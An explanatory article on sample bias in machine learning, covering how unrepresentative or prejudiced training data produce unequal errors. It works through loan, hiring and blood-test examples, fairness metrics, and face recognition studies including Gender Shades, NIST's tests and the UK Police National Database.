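# Sample bias in machine learning: how existing prejudice in collected data reaches a model's decisions

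## What sample bias is and how a model learns from a sample

Sample bias is a systematic difference between the examples a machine learning model learns from and the people it is meant to serve or the quantity it is meant to predict. Instead of writing the rules for a decision, a developer gives a computer past cases with their outcomes, and the computer finds a rule that fits them and can be applied to new cases. Lenders use such rules to approve loans, employers to sort applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The rule tends to reproduce faults in the cases. For instance, the cases may include almost no one from a particular group, or they may record unfair decisions.

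### From a population to a rule

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, revised 2021) follows an imaginary loan model through its stages. The developers first choose a target population, the people about whom the model will make predictions, which might be everyone in the lender's state or everyone who has applied for a loan before. They can rarely get data on all of them, so they work from a sample. For each person in the sample, they record features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, the answer the model must learn to predict. Here the label could be whether the person paid back an earlier loan. Out of 1,000 such records, 600 might go to training, 100 to choosing between candidate models and 300 to a final test.

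Somebody has to choose the label. This is easy for a spam filter, since people mostly agree on which messages are spam. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives a harder case, in which a company wants software that picks out good employees. If the company defines "good" as "rarely late", poorer people who live far from the centre and depend on unreliable transport will look like bad employees, however well they do the job.

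Training is then a search for the rule with the lowest average error on the sample. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of software that marks school science answers, write the average error in the standard way:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ contains the features of example $i$, and $y_i$ is its label. The model's rule $f$ gives the prediction $f(x_i)$ for that example. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between prediction and label; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}(f)$ is the average loss over the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk.

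This formula doesn't include the target population. It uses only the $x$'s and $y$'s in the sample, so sample bias can enter through which cases are included in the sum or through what somebody recorded about each case.

To see how the choice of cases matters, Wang and colleagues split the sum by group. If $n_g$ examples come from group $g$, and $\hat{R}_g(f)$ is the average error within that group, then

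$$\hat{R}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(f)$$

Each group counts toward a model's average error in proportion to its share of the sample. Suppose a sample has 1,000 loan records, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and training must choose between two rules. The first rule gets 4% of group A and 40% of group B wrong, while the second gets 7% of each group wrong. Training selects the first because its average error is lower (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%, against 7%). If the groups were the same size, the first rule's average error would be 22%, and training would select the second. A more flexible model might avoid the trade-off by learning a separate pattern for each group, but it would have only 50 records from which to learn group B's pattern.

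In Wang and colleagues' data from a California science test, high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up about 3.76% of those pupils' answers and less than 1% of all answers. A model trained on this data learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers. It can then mark down a pupil who knows the science but phrases it differently. The gap between the two groups' predicted scores can be wider than the gap in the human marks the model learned from, which researchers call bias amplification.

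### Two meanings of "bias", and two of "sample bias"

In statistics, bias is error in a consistent direction, and it need not involve prejudice. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense. In machine learning, bias can also mean a property of the model. The Next Web's *4 human-caused biases we need to fix for machine learning* (2018) explains that a high-bias model is rigid, responds little to variations in its data and tends to miss complicated patterns. A model needs some bias in roughly this sense, because without a leaning towards some rules over others, it would have to treat every rule that fits the examples as equally likely and could predict nothing about a new case.

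Researchers use the word "bias" inconsistently. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used a program to group the abstracts of 6,520 articles on bias in AI by their vocabulary. Only three of the 18 resulting topics concerned social and ethical bias. Some research communities treated bias as a statistical setting to tune. An earlier survey, *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), concluded that the word most often refers to social discrimination by a trained model. The two findings are in slight tension, although the number of topics on social bias does not show how many papers discuss it.

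*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias from societal bias. It defines statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias refers to objectionable social structures that the data record, possibly with complete accuracy. The paper gives the example of an imaginary dataset that measures crime perfectly. This dataset would have no statistical bias, but it might still be morally biased, since crime rates depend partly on past injustice and on what a society decides to count as a crime.

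"Sample bias" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means only that a sample is unrepresentative. The Next Web gives the example of a self-driving car that developers train only on daytime footage and then send out at night. TechTarget's *What is machine learning bias AI bias* also uses the term for data sets that are too small or too unrepresentative, and both outlets list "prejudice bias" separately. Google's *Fairness*, a unit of the company's machine learning course, makes the same distinction using the terms "selection bias" and "historical bias".

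In the broad use, a sample is also biased when it carries prejudice. Zuiderveen Borgesius comes close to this use when he describes police records as a biased sample because officers had stopped some groups more often than others. From here on, "sample bias" has the broad sense, because a rejected applicant has the same complaint whether the model saw too few people like her or saw many who had been marked unfairly. The drawback is that one term then covers problems that need different fixes.

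*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) borrows a distinction between two kinds of biased data from Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, founders of the AI Now Institute. Some data are biased because they were collected badly, and better methods or cleaning can often fix them. Other data accurately reflect an unequal world. In their example, an analyst predicts career success from promotion records in an industry that systematically promoted men. Cleaning can't fix such records, and any remedy is likely to be political.

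### The smile detector and the job candidates

The first version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, opens with a story about an engineer who is building a system to detect smiles. She notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. Over the next week she collects many more pictures of women, until the sample has equal proportions of women and men, and the system's performance on women improves.

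Her co-worker has a dataset of job candidates, each rated by a human assessor, and wants a model that predicts whether a candidate is suitable. He notices that the model is much less likely to predict that a woman is suitable. Encouraged by the engineer's success, he too collects many more records of women, but his model's behaviour does not change.

The engineer's labels were sound, because a person labelling photographs can see a smile on a woman's face about as well as on a man's. Her problem was that she had too few pictures of women. The co-worker's labels were assessors' opinions, used in place of the candidates' actual qualifications. If assessors marked women down, each new record of a woman also has a marked-down rating, and a larger sample only teaches the model the assessors' habit more exactly. In the formula, both of them raised $n_g$, but the problem in the hiring data was the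 labels, $y_i$.

The revised paper keeps the job-candidate half of the story but replaces the smile detector with a model that detects heart attacks from hospital records. Adding records of women again helps, but this is arguably a less clear example of sample bias because part of the problem could also be in the labels. According to the same paper, a diagnosis can be an unreliable stand-in for a disease, more so for some groups than for others.

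### Historical, representation and measurement bias

Suresh and Guttag use such cases to argue that the term "biased data" is too broad to show how to fix a problem. They distinguish seven sources of harm (six in the paper's first version), three of which arise while people are producing the data.

Historical bias is present even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the data describe a world that is or was unjust. Comparing the data with reality will not reveal this bias, because recognizing it requires a judgment about values.

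Representation bias, or under-representation, occurs when a sample has too few examples of some part of the population for the model to work well there. This can happen when the data comes from a different place or time than the one where the model is used. Data collected in Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or people in Boston thirty years later. It can also happen when the collection method reaches some people more easily than others. For example, researchers who gather data through a smartphone app miss many older and poorer people. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers use widely, also has this bias. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it did markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

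Measurement bias concerns proxies, which are recorded quantities used in place of the ones that matter. Datasets often use arrests as a proxy for crime and grade averages as a proxy for success at university. A proxy can be imperfect, because random error in the labels tends to average out over a large sample, but error that differs between groups remains however large the sample grows. Suresh and Guttag imagine several factories where managers count workers' mistakes to measure quality. If the managers watch one factory more closely, they will record more mistakes there, even if the work is equally good. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from lending, where records of past repayment usually cover only formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so a reliable borrower from such a community can appear to have no repayment history.

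The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. The promotion records accurately show who got promoted in an unfair industry, so they are a case of historical bias. Once an analyst uses promotion as a proxy for ability, the records are also a case of measurement bias.

Suresh and Guttag also express the distinction in symbols. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the features and outcomes that matter. A sampling function $s$ selects people from the population. For those people, the function $r$ turns $X$ into measured features $X'$, and $t$ turns $Y$ into measured labels $Y'$. Collecting more data changes only $s$, so it can fix under-representation if $r$ and $t$ are sound. It does not fix measurement bias, which lies in $r$ and $t$. More of the same data also leaves historical bias in place, because that bias lies in $X$ and $Y$ throughout the population.

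The revised paper softens this conclusion at one point, saying that developers may be able to counter historical bias by designing $s$ to over- or under-sample on purpose, so that the sample no longer mirrors the unjust world. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts reweighting, which counts some examples more than others, as one such remedy, but notes that it involves a judgement about how the world should have been. For under-representation, it recommends deliberately collecting data from each group. For measurement bias, it recommends having experts check whether the proxy means the same thing in every group. It calls these remedies "not interchangeable", and the two colleagues' experience supports this.

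### Why a random sample is not enough

Even a perfectly random sample can contain little data on a small group. Random sampling removes bias in the statistician's sense, because every group appears in roughly its true proportion, but that proportion may be small. Suresh and Guttag give the example of pregnant people, who might be 5% of the adults aged 18 to 40 in a medical dataset. The model has less data on them than on everyone else, so it will probably work less well for them.

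O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, show how sample size alone could produce different estimates for two groups. They imagine a sample of 100 people, 80 from a majority and 20 from a minority, in which exactly 20% of each group has a high income. One combination of features appears in every high earner, 16 from the majority and 4 from the minority, and in no one else. If every underlying rate was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after seeing $K$ high earners among $N$ people with that combination is $(K+1)/(N+2)$. The estimated chance that the next person with the combination has a high income is therefore 17/18, or 94%, for the majority and 5/6, or 83%, for the minority.

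The same pattern appears in real data. O'Neill and Costello report that in a standard dataset on adult incomes, where women are the minority, a model predicted high incomes less often than they occurred, by 25% for women and 17% for men. Across more than 70 subsets of that dataset and one on criminal defendants, a measure built on their small-sample argument correlated with the actual under-prediction (0.56 and 0.85). This evidence is only suggestive, because ordinary decision trees, the kind of model tested, do not apply that argument's formula when they make a prediction. Something else about small groups may be producing part of the effect.

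Sampling in proportion may not even be the best policy for overall accuracy. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for a group $g$ as

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the sample gains members of the group, at a speed set by $p$. The second shrinks as the whole sample grows, at a speed set by $q$, because data from other groups also helps. The coefficients $\sigma_g^2$ and $\tau_g^2$ set the size of the two effects, and $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data is collected. When these constants are the same for every group, the sample that gives the lowest error over the whole population contains a larger share of the minority than the population does, because the 51st example from a small group reduces error more than the 951st from a large one. If $p = 1$, a group that forms 5%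 of the population should get just under 19% of the sample. Real groups will differ in their constants, so this figure is only an illustration. The analysis also assumes that the labels mean the same thing for everyone, and Rolf and colleagues say that more data is unlikely to help where they do not.

Random sampling also does not correct for injustice in the world. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5% of its results would have matched that figure. Suresh and Guttag ask whether it should, and note that Google changed its results to show more women. Whether Google was right depends on what image search is for, which a better sample of chief executives would not settle.

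### Measuring unfairness

Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group. In the loan example above, the lopsided rule was right 94.2% of the time but wrong for two in five members of group B. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the field as starting from such cases, where a model is very accurate on average but still discriminates systematically. Researchers therefore compare results between groups. They usually define these groups by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.

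The usual measures start from a count of right and wrong decisions. Baumann (2025) explains in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that the model typically produces a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that somebody could know how every loan would turn out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
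| Would repay, refused | 12 | 6 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 14 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 56 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the model wrongly flags as having it. The trait here is repaying, so the rate is 8 out of 40 in group A and 14 out of 70 in group B, or 20% in both. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the model misses, which is 12 out of 60 in group A and 6 out of 30 in group B, again 20%. The model correctly flags the other 80% of them, which is the true positive rate. Which mistake is harmful depends on what the model predicts. Here, a person wrongly flagged gets a loan, but a person wrongly flagged by a model that predicts crime may go to jail.

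One common standard of fairness, called equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, and the lender in the table meets it. Another, called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. The lender fails this one because it approved 56% of group A and 38% of group B. To raise group B's rate to 56%, the lender would have to approve 18 more people. Only 6 of the people it refused in group B would repay, so at least 12 of the 18 would default, and group B's false positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 37%.

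Approvals in the table are also less reliable for group B, where 63% of the people approved would repay, than for group A, where 86% would. Mitchell and colleagues review several proofs that if groups differ in how often the outcome really occurs, and the predictions are imperfect, a useful model cannot equalise both kinds of error rate and also make an approval equally reliable for every group. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters in each case.

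These measures also have weaknesses that come from the sample. Error rates compare predictions with a true answer, which in practice is the label. The job-candidate model could have identical true positive rates for women and men, measured against the assessors' ratings, and still be as unfair as the assessors were. Requiring equal selection rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use the label, but for the same reason it doesn't account for any real difference between applicants. Ferrara warns that rates from small groups are noisy enough to raise false alarms. In a group with ten people who would repay, for example, changing one decision about them moves the true positive rate by ten percentage points.

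The measures all count decisions, so they suit what Suresh and Guttag, following Solon Barocas and colleagues, call allocative harm, in which a system withholds a loan, a job or some other resource from a group. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group. Suresh and Guttag's example is a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often for searches of African American names. The harm is allocative if a lender sees the advertisement and turns the applicant down. The search engine still attaches a stereotype to the name if nobody acts on the advertisement, but an error rate would miss that harm because no loan was refused.

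## Too few examples of a group: the case of face recognition

The engineer with the smile detector fixed her model by adding pictures of women, who were under-represented in her data. Researchers have studied under-representation more closely in face software than in almost any other field. Having a small share of the sample can harm a group in two ways: the model has few cases from which to estimate the group's pattern, and the group counts for little in the average error that training minimises. Collecting more data in the same proportions improves the estimates but leaves the group's weight in the average unchanged.

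### One cutoff for two groups

An invented blood test shows the difference. Its scores run evenly from 0 to 100 in two groups of patients. In group A, everyone who scores above 50 needs treatment, and in group B, everyone who scores above 60 does. The model may use only one cutoff, $c$, for both groups. If $c$ lies between 50 and 60, the model misses the patients in group A who score between 50 and $c$, and it sends the patients in group B who score between $c$ and 60 for treatment they don't need. If group A makes up a share $w$ of the sample, the average error in percent is

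$$w\,(c-50) + (1-w)\,(60-c)$$

When 90% of the sample comes from group A, the best single cutoff is 50, which gives an average error of 1%. Each point above 50 raises the average error by 0.9 percentage points because of group A and lowers it by only 0.1 because of group B. At a cutoff of 50, group A has no errors, but 10% of group B gets unnecessary treatment. Adding a million patients in the same proportions would not change the best cutoff.

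With equal numbers from each group, the average error is 5% at every cutoff from 50 to 60. At 50 group B has all the errors, at 60 group A has them all, and at 55 each group has an error rate of 5%. Minimising the average gives no reason to prefer one of these cutoffs, so the outcome may depend on a detail of the software or a few chance records. Deciding which group bears the errors requires another rule besides balancing the data, such as making the worse-served group's error as low as possible, which would put the cutoff at 55. Reweighting group B's records to count as much as group A's would lead to the same tie.

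If the model could tell the groups apart, it could use each group's cutoff and make no errors. But it would need enough patients from group B to find that group's cutoff. With 9 patients, the gap between the highest score of a patient who didn't need treatment and the lowest score of one who did averages about 20 points, and any cutoff inside the gap fits the sample perfectly. With 99 patients, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. In this case more data does help, even if group B's share of the sample stays the same.

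Collections of photographs have the same shortage of cases. Suresh and Guttag note that most ImageNet pictures from outside the United States came from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. A model trained on them therefore has few examples of scenes such as Indian weddings. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested publicly available systems on photographs of household goods from many countries and found that they did worse on goods from poorer ones. The same item can look different or appear in different surroundings, since dish soap may be a bar or a bottle and some families keep their toothbrushes outside a bathroom.

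### How software matches two faces

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it on many pictures of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To compare two new photographs, the program scores how similar their lists are and counts them as a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the user. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

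If the training pictures include few Black women, the program has few examples from which to learn to tell one Black woman from another. It may then produce similar lists of numbers for two strangers, giving them a high score. Since users normally apply one threshold to everybody, this leads to more false positives among Black women. The same problem arose in the blood test, where the single cutoff was too low for group B. The shortage of pictures is the usual explanation for the measured gaps, but nobody tested it properly until years after researchers found them.

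### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of the subject, examined three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, a simpler task than matching faces. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru began with existing benchmarks, the collections of photographs on which researchers compare face-analysis programs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by a six-point scale that dermatologists use for skin type, counting the upper three types as darker. Darker-skinned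 women made up about a fifth of the new collection.

| Share of faces given the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, but skin type alone does not explain the errors, since Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned ones. The make-up of the benchmarks helps explain how the companies could have missed the problem. If darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of a benchmark, as they do in IJB-A, an error rate of 34.7% among them adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. However, the benchmarks were not the companies' training data, which nobody outside could inspect. A shortage of darker-skinned women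 in the training data is a plausible cause of the large gap in accuracy, but the study did not show that it was the cause.

The follow-up gave some support to that explanation. In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested newer versions of the three programs on the same photographs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. Public criticism evidently led the three companies that received it to improve their programs. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data but had also improved the program itself, so the fall can't measure the effect of the data alone.

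### What NIST found

A program can be bad at guessing a person's sex but good at recognising her, because these are different tasks. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that has long tested face recognition products, published a much larger study of face matching. The study mentioned Buolamwini's work but, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, advised caution in drawing conclusions from such studies. According to NIST's announcement, *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*, the agency tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people.

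Most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, NIST found false positive rates for Asian and African American faces that were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the racial gap. The large differences between countries also appeared in good-quality pictures from immigration applications, so poor photographs could not account for the false positives. False negatives varied less between groups and depended more on picture quality.

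In one-to-many matching, which searches a database for a face, African American women had higher rates of false positives. Price (2019) notes in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that this part of the test used a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots, and that a false positive in such a search can lead to a false accusation.

Algorithms vary widely around the average. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, pointed out in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that NIST could not detect any gap in false positives in one-to-many searches for some of the most accurate algorithms. Most algorithms also had fewer false negatives for Black men than for white men. These findings fairly correct the claim that all face recognition fails Black people in every way, but they do little for someone whose local police bought an algorithm with a detectable gap.

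NIST's best evidence about the effect of the training sample came from algorithms developed in China. Western algorithms generally had high false positive rates on East Asian faces, but a number of the Chinese ones had low rates. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) had already found a similar pattern, with a combination of Western algorithms doing better on white faces and a combination of East Asian ones doing better on East Asian faces. The simplest explanation is that developers train on the faces they can easily get, but this is an inference, because NIST received finished algorithms and did not study cause and effect. A developer's country is a rough guide to its training data, and Chinese companies may have differed in other ways, such as the faces on which they tuned and tested their products.

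NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page has a table, last updated in March 2025, showing that the error rates of one-to-one algorithms still vary with age, sex and race. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists as reporting that the best-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio compares groups that differ in age, sex and race all at once, and it doesn't give the absolute risk. If the men's rate were one in a million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That rate could be acceptable at an airport gate, which compares a traveller with one passport photo, but a search through millions of photographs would give the program millions of chances to match the wrong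 face.

### The UK Police National Database

Police forces across the UK make searches of that size in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the program lists the custody photographs that most resemble it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, using an algorithm from Cognitec.

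The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this algorithm. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets. The Metropolitan Police had collected these photographs for an earlier test of another company's software. The laboratory put about 180,000 real custody photographs into the database, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture was not.

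With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the right person isn't in the database. The laboratory's false positive rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
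|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | | | |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| **Right person found, all groups** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

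At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else, compared with one in 250 for a Black man and one in 1,000 for a white woman. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). The exact figures are uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Given the laboratory's margin of error, their true rate at 0.80 is between about 5% and 15%, which is still far above the rate for white women.

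When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between Black and white women grows from about 10 percentage points to 57, but the ratio between their rates falls from about 100 to 5. The police would have to lower the threshold to about 0.72 for white women to have the 9.9% rate that Black women have at 0.80. As in the blood test, the right cutoff differs between the two groups, so a single threshold has to be wrong for one of them. Separate thresholds would be awkward to use, since an officer would have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from a picture, and the law might not allow them.

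A strict threshold for everybody also has drawbacks. At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed the right person in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. A miss may be welcome to someone the police are looking for, but it is less welcome when the police are trying to identify a missing or dead person.

A false positive usually harms someone in the database other than the person in the submitted picture. This stranger, generally of the same sex and ethnic group, may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore calculated who would appear at the top of wrong lists if the mix of people searched for matched arrest figures. It concluded that this mix can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of the top wrong candidates with the arrest-based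 mix, compared with 4% when searches were spread evenly over the groups.

That comparison is correct, but it could make the algorithm look fairer than it is. White men account for 69% of the arrests used in the calculation but only 29% of the top wrong candidates. Asian men account for 7% of the arrests and 27% of the top wrong candidates, and Black women for 1% and 9%. These figures apply to a test database with equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one.

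Image quality probably doesn't explain most of the gap in this test. The laboratory took the volunteers' pictures with the same cameras and rejected blurred ones, although the same camera can still expose light and dark skin differently. The test doesn't show that under-representation caused the gap either, because the laboratory measured a finished product and did not examine the faces Cognitec had trained it on. The software's age is another possible explanation. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database was running version 5.5, from 2020, when version 5.9 was available. Slides by Grother, who leads NIST's face recognition tests, show accuracy improving between 2017 and 2026 and list "use of legacy algorithm" as a risk.

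### What the police and the Home Office did about it

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. It said that in "a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups, and that trained officers check every result. It had bought a new algorithm, which it said the police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The data regulator, the ICO, had learned of the problem only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

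Soon afterwards, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to keep a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The laboratory's table shows how such a complaint can arise. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers the share of searches that find the right person by only 2.4 percentage points, while the share of searches that return a match for someone who is not in the database drops from 32.6% to 0.2%. Many of the "potential suspects" removed by a stricter setting are therefore people who had nothing to do with the case. The police would still have to choose a threshold even if the training sample were changed.

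The inspectorate's November 2026 report counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. These figures don't measure how many of the matches were correct. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some officers had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

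The inspectors also found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The Home Office had defended the old algorithm on the grounds that officers checked its results, and these findings weaken that defence.

The government announced its plans a week before the inspectors' report came out. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog that could seek a court order against a force, and required independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. It also says the new algorithm for database searches, "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", will be available to forces from 2027. A test of a few hundred volunteers can hardly prove that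 an algorithm has no bias. With the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the National Physical Laboratory found the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant.

### Changing the mix of training faces

Researchers have directly tested how much the training sample matters by training the same program on different mixes of faces and comparing the gaps in accuracy between groups. They found that the mix affects the gap by race more clearly than the gap by sex, and that training on equal numbers of faces from each group does not reliably close either gap.

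*Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012) compared six algorithms on mugshots. The commercial ones were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. So were two algorithms whose designers had written the rules by hand instead of training them on examples, so an unbalanced training sample can't explain the gap in those two. The researchers then trained another algorithm on one group at a time. Training only on a particular race or age group improved accuracy for that group, which shows that the sample matters as well.

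For sex, the most thorough test is by Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* From each of two large sets of training photographs, they made seven subsets with different proportions of men and women. They trained a network on every subset with three loss functions, 42 trainings in all, and tested the results on three other collections. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not give equal accuracy. The accuracy gap between the sexes was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, the reverse of what we would expect if under-representation caused the gap. The mix that gave the smallest gap did not give the best accuracy for women, for men or on average, so a developer who aimed only for equality would have made the program less accurate for both sexes than it could have been.

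Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) did the equivalent for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They found that results differed less between races after training only on African faces than after training on a balanced set. Mixes with extra African faces also gave more equal results, so equal shares weren't the fairest mix. This fits the error formula from Rolf and colleagues, in which groups can differ in how fast their error falls with more data. If a program needs more examples to learn one group's faces, training on equal numbers will leave it less accurate for that group.

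Part of the remaining gap comes from the test photographs. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, noticed that women's hair often covers more of the face than men's does. When they chose test pictures with equal amounts of visible face, women's higher rate of false negatives largely disappeared, and when they also balanced make-up, women did better than men. The false positives were harder to remove. Pictures of two different women seemed more alike than pictures of two different men, even when software that had no part in the original matching compared them.

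*On the "Illusion" of Gender Bias in Face Recognition* (Kurz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) searched combinations of 40 features of appearance and found some for which the gap between men and women vanished when the test pictures shared them. The paper concludes that the gap comes from social conventions about appearance, not from biology. That may be too strong, since selecting the combinations that make the gap disappear favours this kind of explanation, but the result does show that counting men and women leaves out much of what matters.

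Skin tone is a weaker explanation than many people assumed. Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues (2020), in *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone*, found no clear evidence that darker skin in itself causes false positives. With one fixed threshold, African Americans had more false positives and white people had more false negatives. Using a different threshold for each group could therefore have removed much of the difference without retraining, at least on their test pictures.

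Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* that people with the same ethnic label do not all add equally to a sample's balance. They trained more than 65 models, and those trained on samples balanced by a continuous measure consistently did better than those trained on equal numbers per label. If they are right, the earlier experiments understated how much a better sample could help, because their samples were balanced only by the number of people per label.

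None of these studies estimates what percentage of the gap between groups comes from the mix of faces in the training data, and a single figure would probably not hold across algorithms. The evidence supports the claim that adding faces from a neglected group usually helps that group, but not the common assumption that a program trained on equal numbers of faces from each group will have equal error rates.

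## Labels that record past decisions: hiring and admissions

In hiring and admissions data, the label is often an earlier human decision, such as whether a panel invited an applicant to interview, rather than a fact, such as who is in a photograph in a face recognition dataset. A model trained on these decisions learns to predict whom the institution would choose, and those may not be the people who would do well.

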